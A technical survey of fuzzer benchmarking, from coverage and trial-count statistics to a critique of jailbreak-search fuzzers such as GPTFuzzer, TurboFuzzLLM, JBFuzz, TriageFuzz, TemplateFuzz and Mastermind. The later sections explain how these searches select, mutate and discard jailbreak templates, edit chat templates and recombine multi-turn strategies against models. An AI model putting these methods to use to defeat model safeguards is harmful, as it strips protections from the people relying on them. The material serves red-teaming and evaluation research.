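In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) examined how well coverage predicts bug finding. Schloegel and colleagues summarize the evidence as showing that the two correlate strongly, but that coverage may still be an inaccurate substitute for counting bugs. The overall correlation is strong because runs that explore most of a program find many more bugs than runs that barely get into it. But two good fuzzers may differ by only 2% in coverage, and such a small difference may not predict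 which of them finds more bugs.

Magma's separate records of reaching and triggering bugs help explain the gap. In the 24-hour runs, the fuzzers reached 74 bugs but triggered only 43. They all reached one bug in OpenSSL, an encryption library, within about ten seconds, but took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it. After those ten seconds, coverage of the faulty line could not measure further progress on that bug. Some of the 31 bugs reached but not triggered may be impossible to trigger, since Hazimeh and colleagues had working examples for only 54 of the 118.

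Similarly, in the schedule experiments by Luo and colleagues, the schedule with the best coverage on most programs did not find the most bugs. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman recommend measuring both coverage and bug finding on at least ten real programs, with at least ten trials of at least 12 hours, and preferably double each of these numbers.

### The 2024 audit

Schloegel and colleagues checked how far researchers had followed such advice. They found 289 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 at seven leading security and software engineering conferences and reviewed 150 of them, chosen at random.

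| Practice | Share of the 150 papers |
|---|---|
| Used the Mann-Whitney test | 37% |
| Used it with five or fewer trials | 15% |
| Used no statistical test | 63% |
| Measured effect size with A12 | 10% |
| Gave no measure of uncertainty | 73% |
| Had fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment | 55% |
| Had at least one 24-hour experiment | 56% |
| Used no standard benchmark | 61% |
| Did not disclose the seeds used | 50% |

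None of the 32 earlier papers had used a statistical test, so 37% is an improvement. But two fifths of the papers that used the Mann-Whitney test ran five or fewer trials, and with so few the test can miss even large differences. Researchers seem to have adopted the 24-hour limit more readily than statistical tests.

The audit also examined CVEs, the public vulnerability identifiers that researchers often count to show a fuzzer's value. Of 339 CVEs claimed in 35 of the papers, developers had acknowledged only 43% and ignored 20%, and 11% were invalid. Most of the rest were not yet public.

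Schloegel and colleagues tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm any paper's claims. They had chosen papers whose evaluations caught their attention, so this is not an estimate of how often fuzzing research fails to replicate. They could not rerun one fuzzer, SoFi, because parts of its code were missing. Browser developers had rejected all seven vulnerabilities that the SoFi paper claimed to have found in major browser engines.

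EcoFuzz, the bandit-based scheduler, was another of the eight. Schloegel and colleagues measured its branch coverage over time on three programs where it had originally found the most paths. EcoFuzz covered fewer branches than AFL and AFLFast in every comparison except one, where it was about level with AFLFast. Its designers replied that they had optimized for paths per input, not branches per hour. Both results can be correct, but the original gain in paths does not mean that EcoFuzz explores more of the code in a day.

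In its original evaluation, DARWIN, a fuzzer that adapts its choice of mutations, had the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs. In the reproduction by Schloegel and colleagues, it was clearly best on 4 of 18. They also built a version that changed the mutation settings at random, and its coverage did not differ significantly from DARWIN's. As in the energy experiments by Fioraldi and colleagues, a random baseline raised doubts about a gain that a comparison with AFL seemed to support.

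### How many trials are enough

Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten trials, FuzzBench normally runs 20, and Klees and colleagues used 30. *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, by Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, calculates how many trials a comparison needs and tests whether the usual number gives stable results.

Nine FuzzBench experiments from 2021 compared the same versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs, usually with about 20 trials each. The fuzzers' ranking by median coverage was the same in all nine experiments for only one program. The second-best fuzzer in one experiment sometimes came ninth in another. For the download tool curl, Honggfuzz beat AFL++ in the 25 May experiment but lost to it in the 29 May experiment.

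The number of trials needed depends on the difference between the fuzzers and on the noise. Zhang and colleagues measure noise by the coefficient of variation, CV, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the new fuzzer's true average is higher by a proportion P, each fuzzer needs about

n ≈ 1.80 / (Φ(P / (√2 × CV)) − 1/2)²

trials, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives a 95% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. The formula gives these approximate numbers:

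| True improvement | Trials per fuzzer, CV = 5% | Trials per fuzzer, CV = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 27 |
| 5% | 27 | 94 |
| 2% | 145 | 569 |

For small improvements, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. If results follow a normal distribution with the same spread for both fuzzers, the term with Φ equals A12. Detecting an effect at the threshold for "large" (0.71) then takes about 41 trials per fuzzer, and detecting one at the threshold for "small" (0.56) takes 500. Accepting a lower chance of detection would reduce these numbers, but ten trials can reliably detect only very large effects.

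The calculation indicates that 20 trials are enough to distinguish about 55% of the pairs of fuzzers in the FuzzBench data. On every program, at least one pair of AFL's descendants requires more than 20 trials. Telling AFL from AFLFast takes an estimated 18 trials on the font library FreeType but 151 on the image library libpng.

Fuzzing runs can differ widely even when the fuzzer's random numbers are fixed. Zhang and colleagues fixed them in AFL++ and ran it about 100 times on the database SQLite for 23 hours each. The number of inputs it tested in each run still ranged from 47 million to 640 million. Small differences in running time or in the program's behaviour can change which seeds AFL++ keeps or chooses, and each changed choice affects all the later ones.

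Since hundreds of trials are often impractical, Zhang and colleagues suggest a small pilot experiment to find programs that distinguish fuzzers well. Researchers would need to choose those programs without regard to which fuzzer wins, or they could end up selecting targets that favour one fuzzer.

### A checklist of pitfalls

| Pitfall | Result that exposed it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Running each fuzzer once | Klees and colleagues had single runs on nm in which AFL beat AFLFast, although AFLFast's median was nearly three times as high. | Repeat every run and report the spread. |
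| Using too few trials | Zhang and colleagues found that rankings from about 20 trials often changed when the experiment was repeated. | Calculate the number from the noise and the smallest difference that matters. |
| Testing one starting corpus | On nm, Klees and colleagues saw AFLFast's lead vanish with a valid seed. | Use several corpora, including an empty file. |
| Giving fuzzers different seeds | In the published files for the fuzzer PolyFuzz, Schloegel and colleagues found seeds that covered 814 edges for PolyFuzz and 218 for a rival. Its developers say their own tests used equal sets. | Share and publish the seeds, and report their initial coverage. |
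| Stopping early | On Magma, Hazimeh and colleagues found different leaders after one day and seven days. | Plot results over time. |
| Counting crashes as bugs | MemLock had many more unique crashes than AFL on three programs, but Schloegel and colleagues traced them to three bugs, against AFL's four. | Count known bugs or trace each crash to its cause. |
| Treating a time limit as a discovery time | Kim and colleagues found that the usual test cannot account for trials that time out. | Use survival analysis. |
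| Relying on artificial bugs | On LAVA-M's largest program, Hazimeh and colleagues saw two fuzzers trigger over 700 bugs each and five trigger one each. | Use varied, real bugs. |
| Choosing a narrow set of programs | Wolff and colleagues found that program size shifts AFL++ and LibFuzzer in opposite directions. | Vary the programs and report how the ranking depends on them. |
| Measuring coverage unequally | FishFuzz's lead over AFL++ on c++filt fell from 8.44% to 1.69% when Schloegel and colleagues stopped counting code that only FishFuzz had tracked. | Measure every fuzzer's inputs on the same neutral build. |
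| Using an outdated baseline | FuzzJIT's paper reported up to 33% more coverage than its rival Fuzzilli, but Schloegel and colleagues measured 2% to 12% less and suspect that the original comparison used an old version of Fuzzilli. | Use current versions and include a random variant of the new method. |
| Changing the target's conditions | MemLock found its claimed crashes in the program flex only when Schloegel and colleagues kept an artificially low memory limit that its paper had not mentioned. | Test under normal conditions and disclose every change. |

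## Experiments with fuzzers built for jailbreaks

Researchers who build jailbreak searches run the same kinds of comparison as fuzzing researchers, usually with fewer trials. This work began with *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which adapted AFL's loop to jailbreak templates. A revised version with new experiments, LLM-Fuzzer, followed in 2024. Later searches have changed nearly every part of the design and report much higher success rates. Those gains could come from choosing templates better, starting from better ones, mutating them better or abandoning bad ones sooner.

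### How GPTFuzzer chooses templates

GPTFuzzer can choose the next template at random, in rotation (round-robin), with a bandit formula or with a tree search. The bandit formula, called upper confidence bound (UCB), gives every template a score, and the search mutates the template with the highest one:

score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1)).

r̄ is the average reward that the template's mutants have earned, N is the number of rounds, n is the number of times the search has chosen the template, and c is a constant. If the search tries each mutant on 100 requests, the reward is the share of requests on which the mutant succeeds. The square root is a bonus for templates that the search has rarely chosen.

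Suppose that after 100 rounds, template A has an average reward of 0.30 over nine turns and template B has an average of 0.05 over four. With c = 1, A scores 1.26 and B scores 1.41, so the search tries B again. With c = 0.1, the scores are 0.40 and 0.19, so it returns to A. A short search needs a small c because, with c = 1, a template that has had six turns in 500 rounds still gets a bonus of about 1.3, more than the largest possible reward.

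Yu and colleagues worried that UCB would keep returning to the descendants of one early success. Their alternative arranges the templates in a tree. The starting templates branch off a common root, and each new template that the search keeps becomes a branch of the template it came from. The search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

r̄ + c × √(2 ln(visits to the parent) / (visits to the branch + 1)).

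Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search continues to the end of a branch, so it never returns to a template that has already produced a successful mutant. The modified version, MCTS-Explore, stops at each step with probability p and mutates the template it has reached. It also lowers the reward for long branches. If a mutant succeeds on a share R of the requests and the path to its parent has length L, then

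reward = the larger of R − α × L and β, whenever R is above zero.

Yu and colleagues set p to 0.1, α to 0.1 and β to 0.2 in LLM-Fuzzer. Taken literally, the formula discards much of the detail in R. The path to a starting template has length two, counting the root, so a mutant gets a reward of 0.2 whether it succeeds on 1 request in 100 or on 40. On a resistant model, where few templates succeed on more than 40% of requests, the reward would show little more than whether a mutant worked at all.

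GPTFuzzer's rule for keeping templates is equally coarse. When it works on 100 requests at once, it keeps any template that succeeds on at least one. This is somewhat like AFL's novelty search, because a template that fails on the other 99 requests stays in the corpus and can be improved later. In a search on a single request, the rule keeps only templates that succeed on that request, so it can't retain partial successes.

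### The ablation on Llama-2-7B

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. Yu and colleagues ran theirs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, with 100 requests and 50,000 queries. They changed only how the search chooses templates. The table gives the top-1 ASR, the share of requests for which the search's best template works, and the top-5 ASR, the share for which at least one of its five best templates works.

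| Choice of template | Top-1, 2023 | Top-5, 2023 | Top-1, 2024 | Top-5, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 55% | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| Round-robin | 29% | 59% | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary tree search | – | – | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% | 57.8% | 85.0% |

The 2024 figures are averages of five runs on a harder set of requests, on which none of the 77 starting templates worked.

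The small budget may explain why selection made a much larger difference here than in most fuzzing experiments. The 50,000 queries allow 500 new templates, or about six for each of the 77 starting templates, compared with AFL's 80,000 inputs from a single seed. On Llama-2, 47 of the 77 starting templates failed on every request in the 2023 set, so a random first choice had a 61% chance of picking one of them.

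The advantage of MCTS-Explore over UCB is much less certain. With 100 requests, the sampling error of the gap between 60% and 55% is

√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 points, which is more than the gap itself. This does not yet include the variation between runs. Both searches used the same requests, so a comparison request by request might be more precise, but the totals alone can't provide it.

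Across the five runs in 2024, MCTS-Explore's top-1 ASR had a standard deviation of 2.99 points. If UCB's results varied as much, the 4.0-point gap between the two averages would have a standard error of 1.9, and a t-test would give a p-value of about 0.07. Under the same assumption, MCTS-Explore's 7.6-point lead over ordinary tree search would be statistically significant. UCB alone achieves 83% of MCTS-Explore's improvement over random choice. Most of the benefit therefore comes from favouring templates with a good record, and the tree adds a few points at most.

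Top-1 ASR also rises when a search finds more good templates, even if none is better than the rest. Imagine a search that finds 20 templates, each of which works on half of all possible requests. On a sample of 100 requests, their measured rates would scatter by about 5 points around 50%. If the templates succeeded independently of one another, the highest measured rate would average about 59% with 20 templates and about 56% with five. Testing the top templates on new requests removes this bias. Yu and colleagues did so in a separate experiment on transfer to other models, but the rates in the ablation come from the requests that guided the search.

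They also tested the five mutation operators, which write a new template in a similar style, blend two templates, or lengthen, shorten or rephrase one. In 2023 they ran the search with one operator at a time. Blending did best, with a top-1 ASR of 47%, and shortening did worst, with 23%. In 2024 they removed one operator at a time. Removing rephrasing lowered the ASR least, by 2.2 points, and removing lengthening lowered it most, by 6.4 points, though differences of a few points among these variants could easily be noise. The search evidently needs more than one operator, but no single operator is essential. The poor result for shortening fits the suspicion that length is part of why some templates work.

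### What the best five templates cost

Before fuzzing Llama-2 in 2023, Yu and colleagues tried all 77 templates on all 100 requests. At least one template worked on 54 requests. For each of the other 46, they ran a separate search of up to 500 queries, starting from four different pools of templates. They used the same pools for a longer search of 50,000 queries across all 100 requests.

| Starting pool | Hard requests solved | Average queries | Top-1, long search | Top-5, long search |
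|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 177.54 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 105.62 | 47% | 90% |
| The best 5 | 46 of 46 | 22.47 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that never worked | 21 of 46 | 358.91 | 53% | 93% |

Starting from the best five templates cut the average from 177.54 queries per hard request to 22.47. But identifying those five took 77 × 100 = 7,700 queries, or about 167 for each of the 46 hard requests. Including these queries raises the average to about 190, slightly more than the search needed without any ranking. Because the ranking saves about 155 queries per hard request, it would reduce the total only with at least 50 hard requests.

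However, the ranking's query count should not include all 7,700 queries, because the same screening also identified the 46 hard requests and solved the other 54. A tester who wants to know which requests are hard has to run most of those queries anyway.

Screening could also take far fewer queries. Trying each template on 20 requests would take 1,540 queries. The best template on Llama-2 worked on 20% of requests. A template with that success rate has a 99% chance of working at least once in 20 tries, compared with 18% for a template with a 1% success rate. Twenty tries per template would be enough to discard most of the poor templates, but not to rank the good ones exactly.

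The results also bear on whether a jailbreak search should minimize its corpus by past success. None of the templates had worked on the 46 hard requests, so their ranking came only from the easier ones. That ranking still predicted very well which templates would lead to jailbreaks of the hard requests after mutation. But the 47 templates that had never worked also led to jailbreaks of 21 hard requests, and in the long search they did about as well as the other pools. Dropping templates that have never worked therefore helps a lot when the tester's budget is small but little when it is large.

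The same thing happened on ChatGPT, where only three templates had failed on every request. Starting from those three, the search found a template that worked on all 100 requests. On Vicuna-7B, only one template had failed on every request, and the search starting from it reached a top-1 ASR of only about 40%, although Vicuna-7B is an easier target. A single starting template gives the search little variety to build on.

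### The successors

*PAPILLON* (September 2024), an early successor to GPTFuzzer, also builds on fuzz testing. *TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon Web Services, reworks GPTFuzzer to need fewer queries. *JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) replaces GPTFuzzer's slow steps with fast ones. TemplateFuzz, TriageFuzz and Mastermind, all from 2026, depart further from GPTFuzzer. TriageFuzz, from *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), is designed for very small budgets. Mastermind, from *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), is built for whole conversations.

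| Search | Choice of what to mutate | Mutation | Rule for stopping or discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurboFuzzLLM | Learns which templates and operators have worked | GPTFuzzer's five operators and five new ones | Abandons a template after a series of failures; drops solved requests |
| JBFuzz | Random, weighted by past success | Swaps words for synonyms | Stops after 1,000 attempts, three hours or success on every request |
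| TemplateFuzz | Tree search that prunes stagnant branches | Edits the formatting around the user's message | Keeps only templates with above-average success |
| TriageFuzz | Gives more mutants to prompts that seem close to success | Rewrites the parts most associated with refusal | Stops at the first jailbreak |
| Mastermind | Starts from strategies that worked on similar requests | Recombines strategies | Ends a conversation after repeated refusals |

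### TurboFuzzLLM and the value of giving up early

Goel and colleagues gave each search 4,000 queries for 200 requests, an average of 20 per request. GPTFuzzer tries every new template on every remaining request, so it runs out of queries after little more than 20 templates. That is fewer than the 77 templates it started with in the original experiments, and it leaves the tree search with almost no past results to guide its choices. On GPT-4o, GPTFuzzer solved 28% of the requests, while TurboFuzzLLM solved 98%.

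TurboFuzzLLM tries the requests in random order and abandons a template once it has failed on 10% of them in a row. With 200 requests, a useless template uses up 20 queries instead of 200. AFLFast applies the same principle by giving a new seed little energy at first.

The rule rarely discards a good template at the start of a search. A template that works on 20% of requests has about a 1% chance of failing on all of the first 20, and one that works on 5% has a 36% chance. The risk grows as the search solves requests and removes them, because the limit can fall to four failures, and the template with a 20% success rate has a 41% chance of failing four times in a row. TurboFuzzLLM has an operator that leaves a template unchanged, so the search can return to one it dropped too soon.

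The ablation on GPT-4o removed these changes separately and in groups:

| Version | ASR | Queries per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| TurboFuzzLLM | 98% | 20.31 |
| Without the new selection rules | 76% | 26.14 |
| Without the new mutation operators | 54% | 37.06 |
| Without the warm-up | 93% | 21.39 |
| Without early exit | 31% | 65.59 |
| Without early exit or warm-up | 42% | 47.89 |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% | 73.32 |
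| GPTFuzzer with 20,000 queries | 69% | 143.95 |

Removing early exit hurt performance the most, partly because of how early exit interacts with the warm-up, in which TurboFuzzLLM tries the original templates before mutating any. Without early exit, about 20 original templates use up the whole budget. If Goel and colleagues started from a collection as large as GPTFuzzer's, this version may never have mutated a template, much as AFL never got through its full collection of images for Guetzli. That would explain why also removing the warm-up raised the success rate from 31% to 42%.

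The losses also overlap. Removing the selection rules causes a loss of 22 points, removing the operators 44, and removing early exit and the warm-up 56. These add up to 122 points, but removing all three groups together loses only 70, so it makes no sense to credit each component with a fixed share of the gain.

The selection results are harder to interpret. TurboFuzzLLM chooses templates with a simple bandit method, and replacing it with GPTFuzzer's tree search lowered the success rate to 72%. Choosing operators at random instead of learning which ones work lowered it to 75%. Making both changes lowered it only to 76%, a smaller loss than either caused alone. Each method may make up for the other's absence, or results may vary by several points from run to run. Goel and colleagues report one figure for each version and no measure of spread.

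Two of the five new operators account for most of the benefit from mutation. One adds fixed text, and removing it reduced performance by 29 points. The other has the mutating model identify how an earlier successful template differs from its original and apply the same changes to other templates. Removing it reduced performance by 37 points. Because this operator uses the record of the search, as a selection rule does, selection and mutation are not fully separate.

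TurboFuzzLLM's improvements over GPTFuzzer made less difference on weak targets. Both fuzzers jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 7B on every request. GPTFuzzer needed 3.12 queries per jailbreak on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 13.10 on Gemma 7B, while TurboFuzzLLM needed 2.84 and 6.88. On harder targets, giving GPTFuzzer more queries closed part of the gap. On GPT-4o, five times the query budget raised GPTFuzzer's success rate from 28% to 69%.

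### JBFuzz and new starting templates

JBFuzz starts with new templates, which Gohil had a chatbot write around themes that earlier research had associated with success. It mutates a template by giving each ordinary word a 25% chance of being replaced with a synonym, which is about 460 times as fast as having a language model rewrite the template. A successful mutant raises the weight of its seed but does not join the corpus, so every mutant is one step from a starting template.

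Gohil compared five selection methods on GPT-3.5. Random choice, weighted random choice, and the bandit methods UCB and EXP3 all solved all 100 requests. The ε-greedy method, which mostly repeats the best seed so far, solved 88%. Random choice needed 624 attempts to solve all the requests, and weighted random choice needed 435.

This is weak evidence about selection, for two reasons. Random choice already produced a jailbreak in 67% of attempts, which left little room for improvement. JBFuzz also draws a request at random for each attempt and can draw requests it has already solved. Even if every attempt succeeded, drawing all 100 requests at least once would take 519 attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 126. Luck in drawing requests could easily produce the gap between 624 and 435.

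The best configuration made 380 attempts and produced about 338 jailbreaks for 100 requests, so well over half of its attempts succeeded on requests it had already solved. Skipping solved requests, as TurboFuzzLLM does, would probably save far more queries than improving the rule for choosing seeds.

Gohil reports that JBFuzz needed 3.8 queries per request on GPT-3.5, against a published figure of 225 for LLM-Fuzzer. Yu and colleagues measured the 225 on requests they had selected because none of their starting templates worked on them. JBFuzz's requests appear to be the unfiltered set from 2023. On that set, an average of 22.4 of the 77 human-written templates worked on each request with the ChatGPT of the time. Picking templates at random, without any mutation, would have taken roughly 3.4 attempts per request at best. JBFuzz faced a later version of the model, so the figures are not strictly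 comparable, but most of its apparent 59-fold advantage may come from easier requests.

The result on Llama-2 is more impressive. On average, fewer than one of the 77 human-written templates had worked on each request, a success rate of about 1%, while JBFuzz succeeded in 34% of its attempts. Swapping synonyms seems too small a change to explain the difference, so the new starting templates probably explain most of it, unless the new judge accepts many more replies as jailbreaks. Running the same templates without mutating them would settle the question. Gohil's ablations varied the selection method, the rate of word swaps and the judge, but not the starting templates.

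JBFuzz failed to jailbreak Llama-2 on nine of the 100 requests. It stopped after 1,000 attempts, an average of about ten per request, while LLM-Fuzzer could make up to 500 queries for a single request. The two therefore reached similar success rates (91% and 90%) with very different amounts of effort on the hardest requests.

### Three searches from 2026

TriageFuzz has the closest counterpart to AFL's energy. After a round in which every prompt fails, it estimates how strongly each one provokes refusal. The estimate, s, comes from the internal activity of a second model that the tester can inspect, since the target shows only its replies. If the search can afford B new prompts in the next round, failed prompt i gets a share of

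exp(−sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(−sⱼ/τ), summed over all the failed prompts j,

where τ controls how strongly the search favours the best candidates. Suppose three prompts have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, τ is 0.2 and B is 10. After rounding, they get eight, two and no new versions. TriageFuzz thus keeps the near misses that GPTFuzzer discards.

The method works only if the two models tend to refuse the same prompts. Chen and colleagues found that rank correlations between different models' scores often approached 0.9, but their test set mixed harmful and harmless prompts. If the two groups are equal in size and every model separates them perfectly, the correlation is 0.75 even when the models' rankings within each group are unrelated. A search depends on agreement within the harmful group, which a test on harmful prompts alone would measure more directly.

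Chen and colleagues tested TriageFuzz on six open models and three commercial ones. With 25 queries per request on Llama-3-8B, it solved 88% of requests, compared with 48.5% for the best competing method and 3% for GPTFuzzer. But 25 queries aren't enough to try each of GPTFuzzer's 77 original templates once, so its low score reflects its slow start more than its final strength. In an ablation on three models, editing the parts of a prompt most associated with refusal took fewer queries on every model than editing random parts. Both versions used the energy rule, which divides the query budget, so the ablation is good evidence for the mutation method but doesn't show whether the energy rule helped.

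TemplateFuzz instead mutates the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks where the system's instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin. Anyone who runs an open model can edit this template, but on commercial models the search can only imitate such edits inside the prompt.

The search keeps a new chat template only if its success rate is above average and the model still answers ordinary questions accurately. It also deletes branches that stop improving. To choose mutation rules, it combines each rule's past success and effect on accuracy into an attack score, then adds a bonus of c₂ × √(ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the search has used the rule. It picks each rule with probability proportional to this total. Suppose two rules have attack scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and the search has used them 40 times and 5 times in 100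 rounds. With c₂ = 0.5, their totals are 0.77 and 0.78, so the search is about as likely to pick the lower-scoring, less-used rule as the other.

*TEMPLATEFUZZ* reports an average ASR of 98.2% on 12 open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters and 90% on five commercial ones. On the open models, it beat other methods by 9.1 to 47.9 percentage points. It differs from those methods in which part of the input it attacks as well as in how it searches, so its lead could come entirely from weaknesses in how models handle formatting. The ablations are better evidence of the search's effect, and *TEMPLATEFUZZ* reports that the mutation rules, the search and the judge each contribute significantly.

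Mastermind mutates plans for a conversation. It first attacks a practice model with 200 requests and extracts short descriptions of the strategies that worked. It then represents an attack as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each stored strategy. For a new request, the search starts from combinations that succeeded on similar requests. It combines two good lists by taking each entry at random from one or the other, and occasionally flips an entry. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 10, so a partly successful conversation can guide the next attempt.

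Li and colleagues tested Mastermind on 15 models with 200 requests and reached an average ASR of 87%, against 70% for the best competing method. GPT-5 was the most resistant target, with an ASR of 60% for Mastermind and 44% for the best competing method. In an ablation using 50 requests on GPT-5, the model that writes the messages succeeded on 30% by itself, and adding a planner raised this substantially. Some of the improvement therefore comes from planning the conversation better, even without evolving strategies. With 50 requests, a rate of 30% has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the ablation can detect large contributions but not small ones.

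Chen et al. and Li et al. both set the models' temperature to zero to limit randomness. Repeated trials are still needed, because Mastermind draws combinations and flips entries at random, and commercial models can give different replies even at temperature zero.

### Selection, seeds or mutation

How much each of these parts matters depends on how often an ordinary attempt succeeds. On GPT-3.5, GPTFuzzer needed only about three queries per jailbreak, and four of the five selection methods in JBFuzz succeeded on every request, so we can learn little from these experiments about how to allocate effort well. A benchmark for these searches needs targets on which random choice usually fails.

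The evidence is strongest for selection because it was tested in five repeated runs on Llama-2. Favouring templates with a good record raised the top-1 ASR by about 20 points over random choice, far more than run-to-run variation could explain. The evidence does not show that more elaborate selection helps further. MCTS-Explore's lead over UCB is doubtful, and a simple bandit method did better than the tree search in a single comparison on GPT-4o.

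With small budgets, the starting templates and the early-exit rule probably matter more than the selection rule. A selection rule needs results from earlier queries to guide its choices, and a budget of 4,000 queries for 200 requests gives it few to work with. Good starting templates help from the first query. On the hard requests for Llama-2, changing the starting pool cut the average number of queries from 359 to 22 with the same selection rule and operators. Early exit helps almost as soon, because it limits how many queries each bad template can use.

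The effect of mutation is harder to judge because the term covers very different operations. Removing any one of LLM-Fuzzer's general rewriting operators made little difference. The operators that clearly helped either reuse an earlier success or focus on the part of a prompt that seems to cause refusal. Both kinds add information to the search, from its own history or from a second model.

None of these ablations isolates the effect of the keep rule, which mattered most in the fuzzing experiments. TriageFuzz keeps its failures as candidates and JBFuzz adds no new templates, yet both report higher success rates than GPTFuzzer or LLM-Fuzzer. JBFuzz's results show that a search with strong starting templates can succeed on most requests without building on the prompts it discovers, at least on the nine models Gohil tested.

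A better experiment would test all eight combinations of old and new starting templates, selection rules and mutation operators, with the same judge and requests throughout. Ten runs of each combination at 4,000 queries per run would take 320,000 queries per target model. Yu and colleagues used about 1.25 million for their five-run comparison of selection methods on Llama-2 alone.

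## Tests of substitutes for code coverage in language models

In AFL, edge coverage distinguishes new behaviour from old and shows partial progress. A jailbreak search needs a similar measure to identify which failed attempts are promising enough to keep. Possible substitutes include the activity of the model's artificial neurons, which a tester with access to the model can record, and categories or scores assigned to prompts and replies.

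### Neuron coverage and TensorFuzz

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, and the number each neuron outputs is its activation. *DeepXplore* (2017), a method for testing image classifiers and similar networks, measured coverage by counting neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input.

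Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the original test images covered an average of 86% of the neurons in eight networks with t at 0, but 1.2% with t at 0.75. Differences in the threshold may explain some conflicting reports. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites a result in which 25 random images of handwritten digits activated nearly every neuron, while in *DeepXplore* all 10,000 test images covered 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks.

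If 25 inputs fill a measure, it cannot guide the rest of a search. Treating every new set of activations as new behaviour is no better, because almost every input would qualify. Odena and Goodfellow's fuzzer, TensorFuzz, instead stores the activations for each kept input as a point, often using only the last layers. It keeps a new input if the distance to the nearest stored point is greater than a chosen limit, L.

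TensorFuzz found inputs that caused numerical errors in a digit classifier, although no image in the dataset did. Odena and Goodfellow had built the classifier to allow such errors. The corpus TensorFuzz keeps depends on the order in which it finds inputs. Suppose the distance threshold L is 1 and three inputs lie on a line at 0, 0.6 and 1.2. TensorFuzz keeps the inputs at 0 and 1.2 if it finds the one at 0 first, but keeps only the input at 0.6 if it finds that one first.

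### Doubts about neuron coverage

Early studies suggested that tests with high neuron coverage found more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests instead that the searches in those studies were looking for adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network err, and would have found many whether or not coverage helped. The title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) expresses a similar doubt.

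Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link between coverage and attack success more broadly. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, using two standard attack algorithms and an added term that pushed more neurons to activate. They then computed the correlation for each of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. Thirty-three correlations were negative. Only two were strongly positive, and they came from the same network under the same attack.

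As Harel-Canada and colleagues increased the weight on activating more neurons, average attack success fell from 65% to 35%. Part of this fall probably came from optimizing for two goals at once. A fuzzer that uses coverage only to decide which inputs to keep does not do this. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against maximizing neuron coverage, but weaker evidence against using it to decide which inputs to keep.

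NLC, a more elaborate measure, uses the variance and covariance of neuron activations. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that it lacks properties any coverage measure should have: adding a test should never lower coverage, the order of the tests should not matter, and there should be a known maximum. For example, if two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set tests everything the smaller one did.

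NLC is designed to avoid this by ignoring inputs that would lower its value. The result then depends on the order of the inputs. Starting with ±5 and adding ±10 gives 62.5, while the reverse order gives 100. On real image sets, Kim and colleagues found that shuffling the same tests changed NLC by as much as 10.4%. In a search that uses such a measure, progress attributed to one seed could really come from the order of the queue.

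They also reject the assumption that a test set revealing more faults must have higher coverage, since a few unusual inputs can expose many faults while leaving most behaviour untested. They advise judging a coverage measure by real or injected faults, or by whether it helps a test generator find faults. The second test is the relevant one for a jailbreak search.

### Coverage criteria under jailbreak attack

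Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested five coverage measures on models of 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions, then added either 500 paraphrases of them or 500 jailbreak prompts. With a good measure, adding the paraphrases should barely increase coverage. The table gives the average increase in coverage in the attention layers, which relate words to one another.

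| Measure | What it counts | 500 paraphrases | 500 jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons above a threshold | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that are ever among the ten most active | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Top-k neuron patterns | Different patterns of most active neurons | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | Clusters of activations a set distance apart | 24.1% | 45.9% |
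| NLC | How much activations vary, alone and together | 2.8% | 44.0% |

Adding 500 prompts to 1,500 is a 33.3% increase, so the pattern measure counted nearly every prompt as new. NLC has the widest gap, but its response to jailbreak prompts ranged from 5% on Llama-2-7B to 109% on the smallest model. Zhou and colleagues prefer the first two measures, which were more consistent.

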